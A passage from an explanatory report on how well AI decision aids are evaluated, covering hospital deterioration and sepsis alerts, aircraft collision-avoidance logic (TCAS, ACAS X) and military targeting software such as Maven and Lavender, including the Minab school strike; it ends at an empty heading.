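The study's best evidence is the result for patients just below the threshold. If deaths had fallen because of better drugs, a milder winter or more nurses on the wards, these patients should have benefited too. But the comparison can't rule out a change that affected only the sickest patients. For example, rapid response teams often discuss end-of-life care with families. If more dying patients then moved to a hospice, fewer would die in hospital, even if nobody lived longer.

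The group of high-risk patients could also have changed. Nurses who know that a score depends on vital signs may measure them more often, and a brief abnormal reading could push a less sick patient over the threshold. Adding such patients lowers the group's death rate even if no lives are saved. RWJBarnabas was also still moving its hospitals to Epic's record system, which was due to finish in October 2024, so staff may have recorded data and treated patients differently for reasons unrelated to the alerts.

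Even if the whole improvement is real, the software may not have caused all of it. RWJBarnabas attributes the fall in deaths to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the rapid response team, so a hospital that bought only the index shouldn't expect the same result.

A randomised trial could have settled more of this. By the same formula, it would have needed only about 1,300 high-risk patients per group to detect a fall from 23.1% to 18.6%. Clustering would have raised that number, perhaps several times over, but a system with 11 hospitals could probably still have run the trial.

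Researchers can also get closer to a fair comparison without randomising anyone. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* uses a regression discontinuity design on four wards of an academic hospital. If the alert sounds at a score of 60, patients who reach 60 are probably much like those who reach 59, but only the first group triggers it. A sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is then probably caused by the alert. The method can't show how the alert affects patients with much higher scores, who may have the most to gain. The study's main outcome was escalations in care, such as calls to the rapid response team and transfers to intensive care, rather than deaths.

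Researchers can also compare hospitals that have a tool with similar ones still waiting for it. Taj and colleagues describe a 2020 study of a different deterioration score, which 19 US hospitals introduced one after another, with nurses reviewing the scores remotely. Among patients whose scores reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running. This design avoids the main weakness of a before–after study, but the order of the hospitals wasn't random, so the best-prepared ones may have gone first.

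### Sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) became one of the best-known AI tools said to save lives after a 2022 study at five US hospitals. The software monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before they were given antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

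Every patient in this analysis had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with slow or absent ones rather than care with and without TREWS. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the sepsis is obvious and easy to treat, or because the ward has enough staff. Those patients would probably do better even without the software. Prompt responses could also look less effective than they were if clinicians hurried to the sickest patients first. The researchers adjusted for factors in the records, but Taj and colleagues still rate the risk of confounding as serious.

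A cluster-randomised trial in the emergency department of a Thai hospital made a fairer comparison, although it measured the speed of treatment rather than deaths. Its researchers assigned whole shifts either to a machine-learning sepsis alert on a shared screen or to a conventional alert based on fixed rules. Taj and colleagues report these results for the 574 patients with sepsis:

| | Machine-learning alert | Rule-based alert |
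|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 256 | 318 |
| Antibiotics within one hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Antibiotics within three hours | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Median time to antibiotics | 46 minutes | 50 minutes |

The median wait fell by only four minutes, so the new alert seems to have helped most with patients who would otherwise have waited a long time. This trial can't show whether the faster treatment saved lives. The two groups may also have differed, because staff knew which alert was running and a more sensitive alert could have led them to diagnose sepsis in milder cases.

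### An electrocardiogram alert that reduced deaths

Only one randomised trial in the review, from Taiwan, reported fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues tested software that reads a hospital patient's ECG and estimates the risk of death. They randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. Physicians received the AI's report for patients in the alert group, with a warning if the risk was high.

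Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, so the benefit may be much smaller than the observed 0.7 points.

The reduction occurred mainly among patients whose ECGs the software had classified as high-risk. Their rate of death was 31% lower with the alert (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). Taj and colleagues count this concentration in one subgroup as a limit on the evidence, but it could equally be a reason for confidence. Only high-risk patients triggered a warning, so an effective alert should help them, and an equal benefit among other patients would have been harder to explain. The trial's researchers had also planned the subgroup analysis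 in advance.

The same physicians treated patients in both groups, and the alert may have influenced how they treated the control group. That would have made the alert look less effective, so it can't explain the benefit. A larger concern is that the results of one trial in one country may not apply elsewhere, especially where doctors respond to warnings differently.

Another Taiwanese trial shows that finding more disease doesn't necessarily reduce deaths. An ECG alert for weak hearts led to more new diagnoses among 13,631 hospital patients (1.5% with the alert, 1.1% without), but deaths within 30 days did not differ. A month may be too short for heart treatment to have its full effect. The increase in diagnoses should also be treated with caution, because Taj and colleagues found that the researchers had changed the main outcome and updated the trial's registration after collecting their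 data.

### The stepped-wedge trial in South Korea

Two randomised trials of deterioration scores in the United States had different results. In the CoMET trial, hospitals displayed an AI's risk estimates without requiring anyone to act on them, and patients did no better. CONCERN, a cluster-randomised trial of a warning score that draws on nurses' records, found fewer deaths (Rossetti, 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*) object that the CONCERN trial took place largely where the score was developed, so hospitals elsewhere might not see the same benefit.

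Kim and colleagues designed a trial, VITAL-MD, to test DeepCARS, a finished product from the Korean company VUNO, at hospitals that had never used it. DeepCARS uses four vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. Four university hospitals began with their usual warning scores and switched to DeepCARS one at a time in random order, with a seven-day gap at each switch for staff to adjust. When an alert sounds, the rapid response team reviews the patient, but nobody has to change the treatment.

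The trial ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect the main results in 2027. They will count cardiac arrests among patients whose score passed the alert threshold at least once. They expected about 7,000 such patients among roughly 73,000 admissions. They assumed that 6.7% of these high-risk patients would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and that DeepCARS would reduce the rate by 40%.

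An individually randomised trial could detect a 40% reduction with about 2,200 high-risk patients, so the stepped-wedge design roughly triples the number needed. A reduction that large is also optimistic. If the true reduction were 20%, the stepped-wedge trial would need more than four times as many patients, and a statistically non-significant result would not show whether DeepCARS had a worthwhile benefit.

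Random order gives limited protection when there are only four hospitals. If one of them improved its emergency care in the same month that it switched to DeepCARS, its better results might be mistaken for an effect of the software. As with the Epic index, nurses may also check vital signs more often after the switch, which may push milder cases over the threshold. That would lower the rate of cardiac arrest among high-risk patients. Kim and colleagues plan to compare the patients before and after the switch, which should reveal a large change of this kind. They will also compare deaths in hospital, the outcome that matters most to patients, but only as a secondary measure. The study's first author works for VUNO, so it helps that the researchers registered the trial and its main outcome before the first hospital switched.

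## Testing for rare disasters: aircraft collision warnings

The South Korean trial of DeepCARS will probably include several hundred cardiac arrests, enough to compare one warning score with another. Nobody could run such a trial for a cockpit collision warning, because airliners almost never collide. Engineers have to test the warning mainly on simulated encounters, so the results are reliable only if those encounters resemble real ones.

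### The rule of three

Suppose a tool fails disastrously with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. A clean record rules out, at the usual 95% level, any *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, if a supervised live study harms none of its 50 patients, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, researchers need about 300,000 uses without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n for n uses, so they would need about 470,000 uses in total.

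Researchers can't get these numbers for collisions. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, report on a study of nine million flight hours in Europe. Even if no aircraft had collided, researchers could conclude only that collisions happen less than once in three million hours. Comparing two warning systems would take much longer, because researchers would have to wait for collisions with each system. They also couldn't have a control group without a warning system, since large airliners must carry one.

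### How TCAS II chooses its advice

That compulsory system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Congress required it after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. The current type, TCAS II, gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory highlights the other aircraft on a display and announces "Traffic, traffic". A resolution advisory orders a vertical manoeuvre, such as "Climb, climb".

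*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS chooses a manoeuvre. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, works out their positions from the replies and projects the flight paths forward in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close together, it calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay. It picks the direction that leaves more space, then the gentlest climb or descent rate that leaves enough space. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that they don't tell both crews to climb or both to descend.

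The actual rules are much messier than this outline. Engineers wrote them by hand over many years, and the justification for some has been lost, according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010). The rules also cause many unnecessary alerts. About half of the resolution advisories recorded in the United States over several years involved aircraft flying 500 feet apart vertically, a normal procedure when pilots can see each other.

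### How ACAS X works out its advice in advance

The successor, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the handwritten rules with a table of numbers. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also helped to develop TCAS, treated the problem as a Markov decision process. This is a series of choices in which each choice changes the odds of what happens next. The AI Clinician uses the same kind of mathematics. For ACAS X, the method has five steps:

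1. Developers divide the possible situations into states, which combine the aircraft's positions and velocities. They may need as many as 10 million.
2. They list the actions available in each state, which are to stay silent or to issue one of the advisories.
3. They set the costs. A near-collision has a very large cost and an advisory a small one. Reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb costs extra.
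4. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each state, it finds the action with the lowest expected cost, then uses those costs to do the same for the moment before. This is called dynamic programming, and it takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer.
5. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second, allowing for sensor error, and looks up the best action in the finished table.

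An invented example shows how the fourth step works. In it, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory a penalty of 10. One step before a possible collision, two aircraft are level with each other, and the chance that they collide is 40% if the pilot does nothing and 10% if she climbs. Staying silent has an expected penalty of 4,000, and a climb advisory has one of 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the table records "climb" and 1,010. If her aircraft is already well above the other, the chances might be 0.05% and 0.01%. The expected penalty is then 5 for staying silent and 10 + 1 = 11 for a climb advisory, so the table records "silent" and 5.

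To go back another step, the computer needs only those two results. If silence gives a 30% chance of ending up level and a 70% chance of ending up well above, its expected cost is 0.3 × 1,010 + 0.7 × 5 = 306.5. If climbing now cuts the 30% to 2%, its expected cost is 10 + 0.02 × 1,010 + 0.98 × 5 = 35.1, so the table records "climb". The costs assigned to an advisory and a collision determine how much risk justifies a warning, as the alarm threshold does in a sepsis tool. With these numbers, an advisory at the last step is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points.

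Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are almost level, for instance, it can be best to wait a moment and see which ends up higher, because an early order might send the pilot the wrong way.

The table also depends on what developers assume about pilots. In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to react, the system should stay silent in the last five seconds before a collision, because no pilot could respond in time. Real pilots sometimes react faster, so ACAS X allows for a range of delays. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that a system tuned to pilots who always respond as expected can become less safe when they don't.

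### Simulating close encounters

Near-collisions are so rare that replaying old radar data can't measure the risk of collision accurately. Engineers therefore use radar data to build encounter models, which describe how aircraft move when they come close to each other, and generate artificial encounters with the same patterns. For each encounter, a computer simulates the motion of both aircraft, sensor errors, any advisory and the pilots' responses. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace these models back to the mid-1980s. The models on their timeline use between 1,683 and 427,367 recorded encounters.

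Starting each simulation at a close encounter gets around the rule of three by skipping the uneventful hours. Suppose aircraft have a close encounter once every 10,000 flight hours, and one encounter in 100 would become a near-collision without a warning. On average, researchers would have to watch a million hours of real flying to see one near-collision, but only 100 simulated encounters.

The ACAS X team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS. They simulated particular procedures, such as landings on parallel runways, sometimes deliberately including mistakes by pilots or controllers. Finally, they tested unlikely encounters that are especially hard to resolve.

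A simulated near-collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. About one in ten would be an actual collision, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The main measure of safety compares how often this happens with and without the warning system:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system ÷ probability without it

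A ratio of 1 means no benefit, and 0 means that the system prevents every near-collision. In the 2012 simulations, the ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for an early version of ACAS X. For every 1,000 near-collisions without a warning system, there would be about 90 with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X, which is 46% fewer than with TCAS. These can include near-collisions caused by the system's advice. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that ACAS X improves safety by 54%, but that appears to be the share of the TCAS risk that remains.

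ACAS X also cut the overall alert rate by 40%, although not in every situation:

| Normal procedure | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Alerts increased on parallel approaches because the developers hadn't included them in the model they used to calculate the table. Separate tests of parallel approaches revealed the problem.

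The NTSB cites later studies of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which found that it improved safety by 20% and issued 65% fewer alerts than TCAS. The earlier and later figures may come from different encounters, so they aren't directly comparable. Developers may also have given up some of the safety gain to reduce alerts further. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) lists acceptability to pilots as an aim alongside safety.

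Running more simulations doesn't correct errors in the model they use. *ACAS X*, a web page from MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts, mentions billions of virtual flight hours. By the rule of three, a billion hours without a collision would put the collision rate below 3 per billion hours, but only in the simulated airspace. If the model is wrong about how pilots respond, every simulated hour contains the same error.

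### Überlingen and the duty to obey

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a collision warning system, which instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. But an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller while the second crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

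Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the aircraft would have missed each other if TCAS had detected that the first crew wasn't complying and changed the second crew's instruction to a climb. Engineers later changed the software to handle this situation.

After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, also made it explicit that a resolution advisory takes priority over the controller. OPSGROUP, a network for people who work in flight operations, summarises the rule as requiring pilots to obey the advisory unless a greater danger, such as high ground or a stall, prevents them. According to the manual of PSA Airlines, a US regional carrier, TCAS is designed for pilots to respond within five seconds, or two and a half if it strengthens or reverses an advisory.

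Doctors have almost the opposite duty, which is to refuse unsafe advice. In the Imperial College simulation, a physician succeeded by refusing an unsafe dose, and hospitals would not want their staff to give one just because the software recommended it.

Most TCAS resolution advisories occur in normal, safe flight, just as most sepsis alarms on a general ward concern patients without sepsis, so a lower rate of false alarms doesn't explain the difference. But an unnecessary climb usually does little more than briefly change an airliner's altitude, while an unnecessary course of treatment can harm a patient. Pilots also have only seconds to decide, and what is safe for them depends on what the other crew does, so a pilot who uses her own judgement may fly into an aircraft whose crew is obeying TCAS. A doctor usually has time to examine the patient, and can often correct a bad decision later.

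### How often pilots comply

In practice, pilots often don't follow the rule. Drozdowski and Michalski classified only 38% of resolution advisories as followed. In 58%, the crew did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

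FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots told to climb or descend did not reach the required rate, but a slower climb or descent may still have helped, so these figures don't mean that most pilots ignored the warning. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots in a simulator complied for an average of 96.6% of each advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Radar can't show why a crew disobeyed, and the European researchers did not investigate the reasons.

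Even so, low compliance could greatly reduce the benefit of TCAS. Suppose the risk ratio of 0.0896 applies when crews follow the advisory, and TCAS makes no difference when they don't. With 38% compliance, the overall ratio would be 0.38 × 0.0896 + 0.62 × 1, or about 0.65. TCAS would then prevent 35% of near-collisions instead of 91%. The true reduction is probably larger, because a weak or late manoeuvre can be enough, the other crew may also respond, and pilots may be more likely to obey when the danger is obvious. However, manoeuvres in the wrong direction can be worse than no warning. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation behind the study, says the data are "not well placed" to show the effect on safety.

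Training helped in Pritchett and Fleming's simulator. Automating the response produced more cases of full compliance overall but made compliance much worse when the pilot had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers a function in which the autopilot helps fly the manoeuvre. This moves TCAS closer to a system that acts alone, which is easier to justify where pilots already have a duty to obey.

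### The 2025 collision in Washington

Pilots do not always get a resolution advisory before a collision. On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter 278 feet above sea level over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

About 20 seconds before the collision, the jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic". No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS II blocks such advisories when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground. The NTSB concluded that the system had worked as designed.

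PSA trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the crew could only look for the helicopter. They were turning towards a short runway at night in gusty wind, and the spoken alert didn't tell them where to look. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. When another PSA crew flew the same approach in a simulator and got the same alert, both pilots rated the workload as intolerable.

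Designers set the altitude limit because, in early versions of TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground set off resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to avoid many of these alerts, but nobody adjusted the limits. Only one of five PSA pilots whom investigators asked could say at what altitude resolution advisories stop. A pilot who doesn't know this could take the absence of a resolution advisory as a sign that the danger isn't serious.

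Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different equipment:

| Equipment | Reduction in the risk of a near-collision |
|---|---:|
| Jet with TCAS II, resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| Jet with ACAS Xa, resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Jet with TCAS II and current limits, helicopter with its own version of ACAS X | More than 50% |

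With its current limits, ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but still no resolution advisory. Changing where resolution advisories are allowed would have made much more difference than better software.

The simulation behind these reductions covered at least 100 variations of one encounter and assumed that pilots obeyed every resolution advisory. It could not show how many normal landings the lower limits would disrupt, or how safe it is to order a manoeuvre so close to the ground. The NTSB therefore asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to study whether lowering the limits is safe before requiring the change.

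The wider investigation found that other warnings had failed too. An app on the helicopter pilots' tablets could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots rarely watched the tablets on these low routes and their helmets could not play the app's sound. An alarm in the control tower did go off, but the controller was speaking to another helicopter's crew and took about six seconds to respond. The NTSB cites research suggesting that 81% to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance. It lists the limits of the warning systems as a contributing factor. The main causes it names include the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

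The published risk ratios are averages over the encounters in a model, so the accident doesn't disprove them. But a good average is little evidence of how well the system works in a situation where its designers have switched off its most useful function.

### What medicine and war lack

Collision avoidance is a well-defined task, since two aircraft either come within a set distance of each other or they don't. Hospitals don't have such a clear measure for sepsis, which has several competing definitions.

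Engineers can also calculate how an aircraft will move if its pilot climbs, so they can test an order that no pilot has ever received. Nobody has an equally reliable model of how a septic patient would respond to an unusual dose. When deaths are common, hospitals can run outcome trials instead. But if a medical LLM makes a fatal error once in 100,000 patients, a trial would have too few patients to detect it, and hospitals have no simulation they could trust in its place.

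Common standards make each aviation test more useful because regulators can certify one ACAS X table for every manufacturer to install. By contrast, a test of the Epic model at one hospital may not apply at another. But common standards change slowly. Experts completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and by January 2026 no airline was using it.

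Similar tests are even harder to build for military targeting than for medicine, because investigators often can't establish who was at a site, and an enemy who learns what the software looks for can change his behaviour. Pilots on a collision course aren't trying to deceive each other's instruments, which is partly why encounter models work.

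## Military targeting, where outcomes are hard to check

A targeting aid helps armed forces find and choose what to attack. Like a sepsis alarm, it turns data into a warning or a list and leaves the decision to a person. But armed forces often never find out whether the software was right, and they seldom publish what they do learn.

### How a target reaches the person who approves it

The UK's Digital Targeting Web, a network of systems that the armed forces are still building, illustrates the basic sequence. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, divides the web into sensors that detect threats, "deciders" who choose a response, and "effectors", such as jets or artillery, that carry it out. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a ground radar detects a possible enemy tank. The software shows a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check, the drone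 confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby.

Larger systems do more of the work before anyone sees a target. They combine data, for example by working out that a radar trace, a satellite image and an intercepted call all concern the same vehicle. They then pick out possible targets, rank them and pass them to an officer, who approves or rejects each one. These steps also determine what the officer doesn't see. If the software drops a report of a clinic in one of the listed buildings, she can't easily notice the omission, even though she can reject any target on the list. An article in War on the Rocks, a US national security magazine, calls this the "triage trap".

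The best-known system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed in a video how Maven identifies potential targets and queues them for military leaders. He said staff previously did this by hand across eight or nine systems.

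The US military used Maven heavily in its 2026 war with Iran, and officials have publicly confirmed the broad facts. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran Central Command until 2025, as saying that the command had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it against Iran. That successor, Brad Cooper, has said that AI helps his staff process information quickly while people decide what to attack.

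The role of LLMs is less certain. Unnamed sources told Lyngaas that Claude, Anthropic's LLM, had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since been in a legal dispute over limits that the company wanted on military use. According to *The Kill Chain on Your Energy Bill*, a Rational Forum newsletter hostile to the British government's AI policy, Stanley also said in a sworn court declaration that xAI's Grok is part of Maven and that the platform had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. These accounts are too general to show what the LLMs did with any particular target. Testers would need different tests for different tasks, since an LLM that summarises reports might leave out a school near the target, while one that ranks sites might put the wrong site first.

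### Lavender and the disputed 20 seconds

Israel's Lavender software reportedly nominated people rather than places as targets. Most public information about it comes from a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, which interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to The Rational Forum's summary, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that the software was wrong about 10% of the time.

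The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. They say, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack.

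If that is right, much of the human judgement went into setting a threshold. A commander who accepts 70% confidence instead of 90% gets a longer list with more mistakes on it, even if officers then spend an hour on each name. The threshold and the length of the final check both matter, but outsiders know even less about how the commander chose the threshold.

The 10% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. If one in ten people on the list didn't belong there, that would be 3,700 people. If the software instead misclassified 10% of everyone it screened, the share of civilians on the list could be much higher. Suppose it screens a million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and correctly classifies 90% of the fighters and 90% of everyone else. It would flag 27,000 fighters and 97,000 other people, so 78% of those flagged would be civilians. The reported total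 of 37,000 suggests that Lavender wasn't working like this, but the example shows why an error rate alone isn't enough to judge the risk to civilians.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure

To calculate a tool's positive predictive value (PPV), testers need to know which of its alarms were real. Doctors may argue about the definition of sepsis, but they can examine the patient and run more tests. After an air strike, investigators may be unable to reach the site, the explosion may have destroyed the evidence, and the two sides may disagree about who was a fighter. Sensitivity is even harder to calculate, because nobody has a complete list of the military sites the software missed.

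A force could instead compare the software's nominations with its own intelligence files, but this is useful only if the files are right. If the software relied on the same files, an outdated entry would produce a wrong nomination, and the test would count it as correct. Sepsis models have a similar problem when developers train and test them on records in which staff missed the disease.

Accuracy can also fall without any change to the software. Suppose 1% of the sites in a target database change from military to civilian use each year. If nobody updates the database for nine years, about 9% of the entries will be wrong (1 − 0.99^9).

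An enemy may also adapt to the software. If he learns that it looks for trucks around a building, he can park trucks beside an empty warehouse and move his headquarters somewhere with no trucks. A test on last year's images would then overstate how well the software works now.

Some errors are never recorded. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI was involved in 2024 strikes that killed civilians in Iraq. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's admission is useful evidence regardless of who reports it. A force that doesn't log which targets came from software can't compare their error rate with that of targets chosen by people. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing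 to record civilian harm, which would leave it unable to count the errors at all.

Even with good records, a force would need about 3,000 target nominations without an error to show, by the rule of three, that fewer than one in 1,000 wrongly identifies a civilian site. At the pace of the Iran war, the US military could strike that many targets in three days, but investigators could take years to check what was really at each of them.

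### What the rules require and what militaries publish

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, which is one of the hardest parts of validation.

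But the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and a targeting aid is not a weapon. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets an operator has selected. If an officer picks a building from a targeting aid's faulty list and fires a missile at it, a person has still selected the target, so the weapon can comply with the directive. On a plain reading, the directive sets no standard for the accuracy of such lists.

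In separate guidelines from 2020, the Pentagon asks for appropriate human judgement in the use of AI generally, so some policy does cover advisory software. Lyngaas points out that the 2023 directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. When he asked about the current legal guidance on AI in war, a Pentagon official cited that directive and said that responsibility lies with the human operator and the chain of command. This settles who is to blame for an unlawful strike but sets no standard for how accurate the software must be or how long the operator should have to check it. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, and the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems.

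The UK's 2024 policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, uses a similar phrase, "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares it with the US phrase. The UK's targeting policy is a separate document, and part of it is secret. In *Ceri Gibbons v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, a tribunal dismissed an appeal from a man who wanted the Ministry of Defence to release the redacted sections.

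Militaries have good reasons for some secrecy, since publishing the conditions in which software fails would help an enemy hide from it. But a force could publish an overall error rate, or let outside inspectors with security clearance confirm one, without revealing those conditions. The public figures for Maven instead cover how many people it replaces and how many targets it helps to hit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* promises accuracy, precision and speed from the Digital Targeting Web, while *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, criticises "a dearth of outcome metrics".

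### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Pentagon's internal investigation put the number of children killed at 123, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in total, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed.

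The US administration first tried to blame Iran for the strike on the school. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation. Most of what is known about its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Other outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account, so their articles and Bloomberg's count as one source.

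The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that by 2017 commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound, and that images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. According to the article, a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

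The officials also blamed a lack of time and staff. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Bloomberg, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, reported that staff did in days work that had taken weeks or months in previous conflicts. With Maven's help, they prepared some target lists in minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

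The evidence that AI contributed is weaker than the evidence for the database error:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did US missiles hit the school? | Yes. Missile fragments support this, as do the officials' accounts. |
| Was the target record out of date? | Almost certainly. Satellite images showed a school years earlier, and officials say the database still listed a military site. |
| Did staff rely too heavily on Maven? | Anonymous officials from the investigation say so. |
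| Did Maven malfunction, or choose the school by itself? | Nothing public shows that it did. |
| Would slower, unaided staff have avoided the strike? | Unknown. |

The officials said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, the staff made an error of omission. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or any flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Both accounts could be true, since staff may have trusted Maven to do a check that Palantir had never promised.

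After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. An unnamed source said the functions had already found some anomalies. The additions suggest that the earlier version lacked at least some of these checks. The new checks could have saved the school only if they had access to current images or to the analyst's note from 2019.

More time would not necessarily have prevented the strike, because analysts had failed to correct the record for years before anyone was preparing a thousand targets a day. But the fast campaign did remove one of the last chances to catch the mistake, such as a civilian-harm specialist looking at a recent photograph. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting shows AI as part of a human targeting process, not as the decision-maker.

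The United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The White House said that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, had achieved nothing for human rights, and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Resolving this dispute over legal responsibility wouldn't settle how much Maven contributed.

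A joint test before the war could have looked for the problem the officials described. Testers could have planted 50 outdated records among 1,000 realistic targets, then measured how many staff caught with and without Maven. Testing only Maven's ability to recognise buildings in images would have missed the problem, because the software could have described every image correctly while staff assumed it was also checking the records.

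### How people respond to targeting advice

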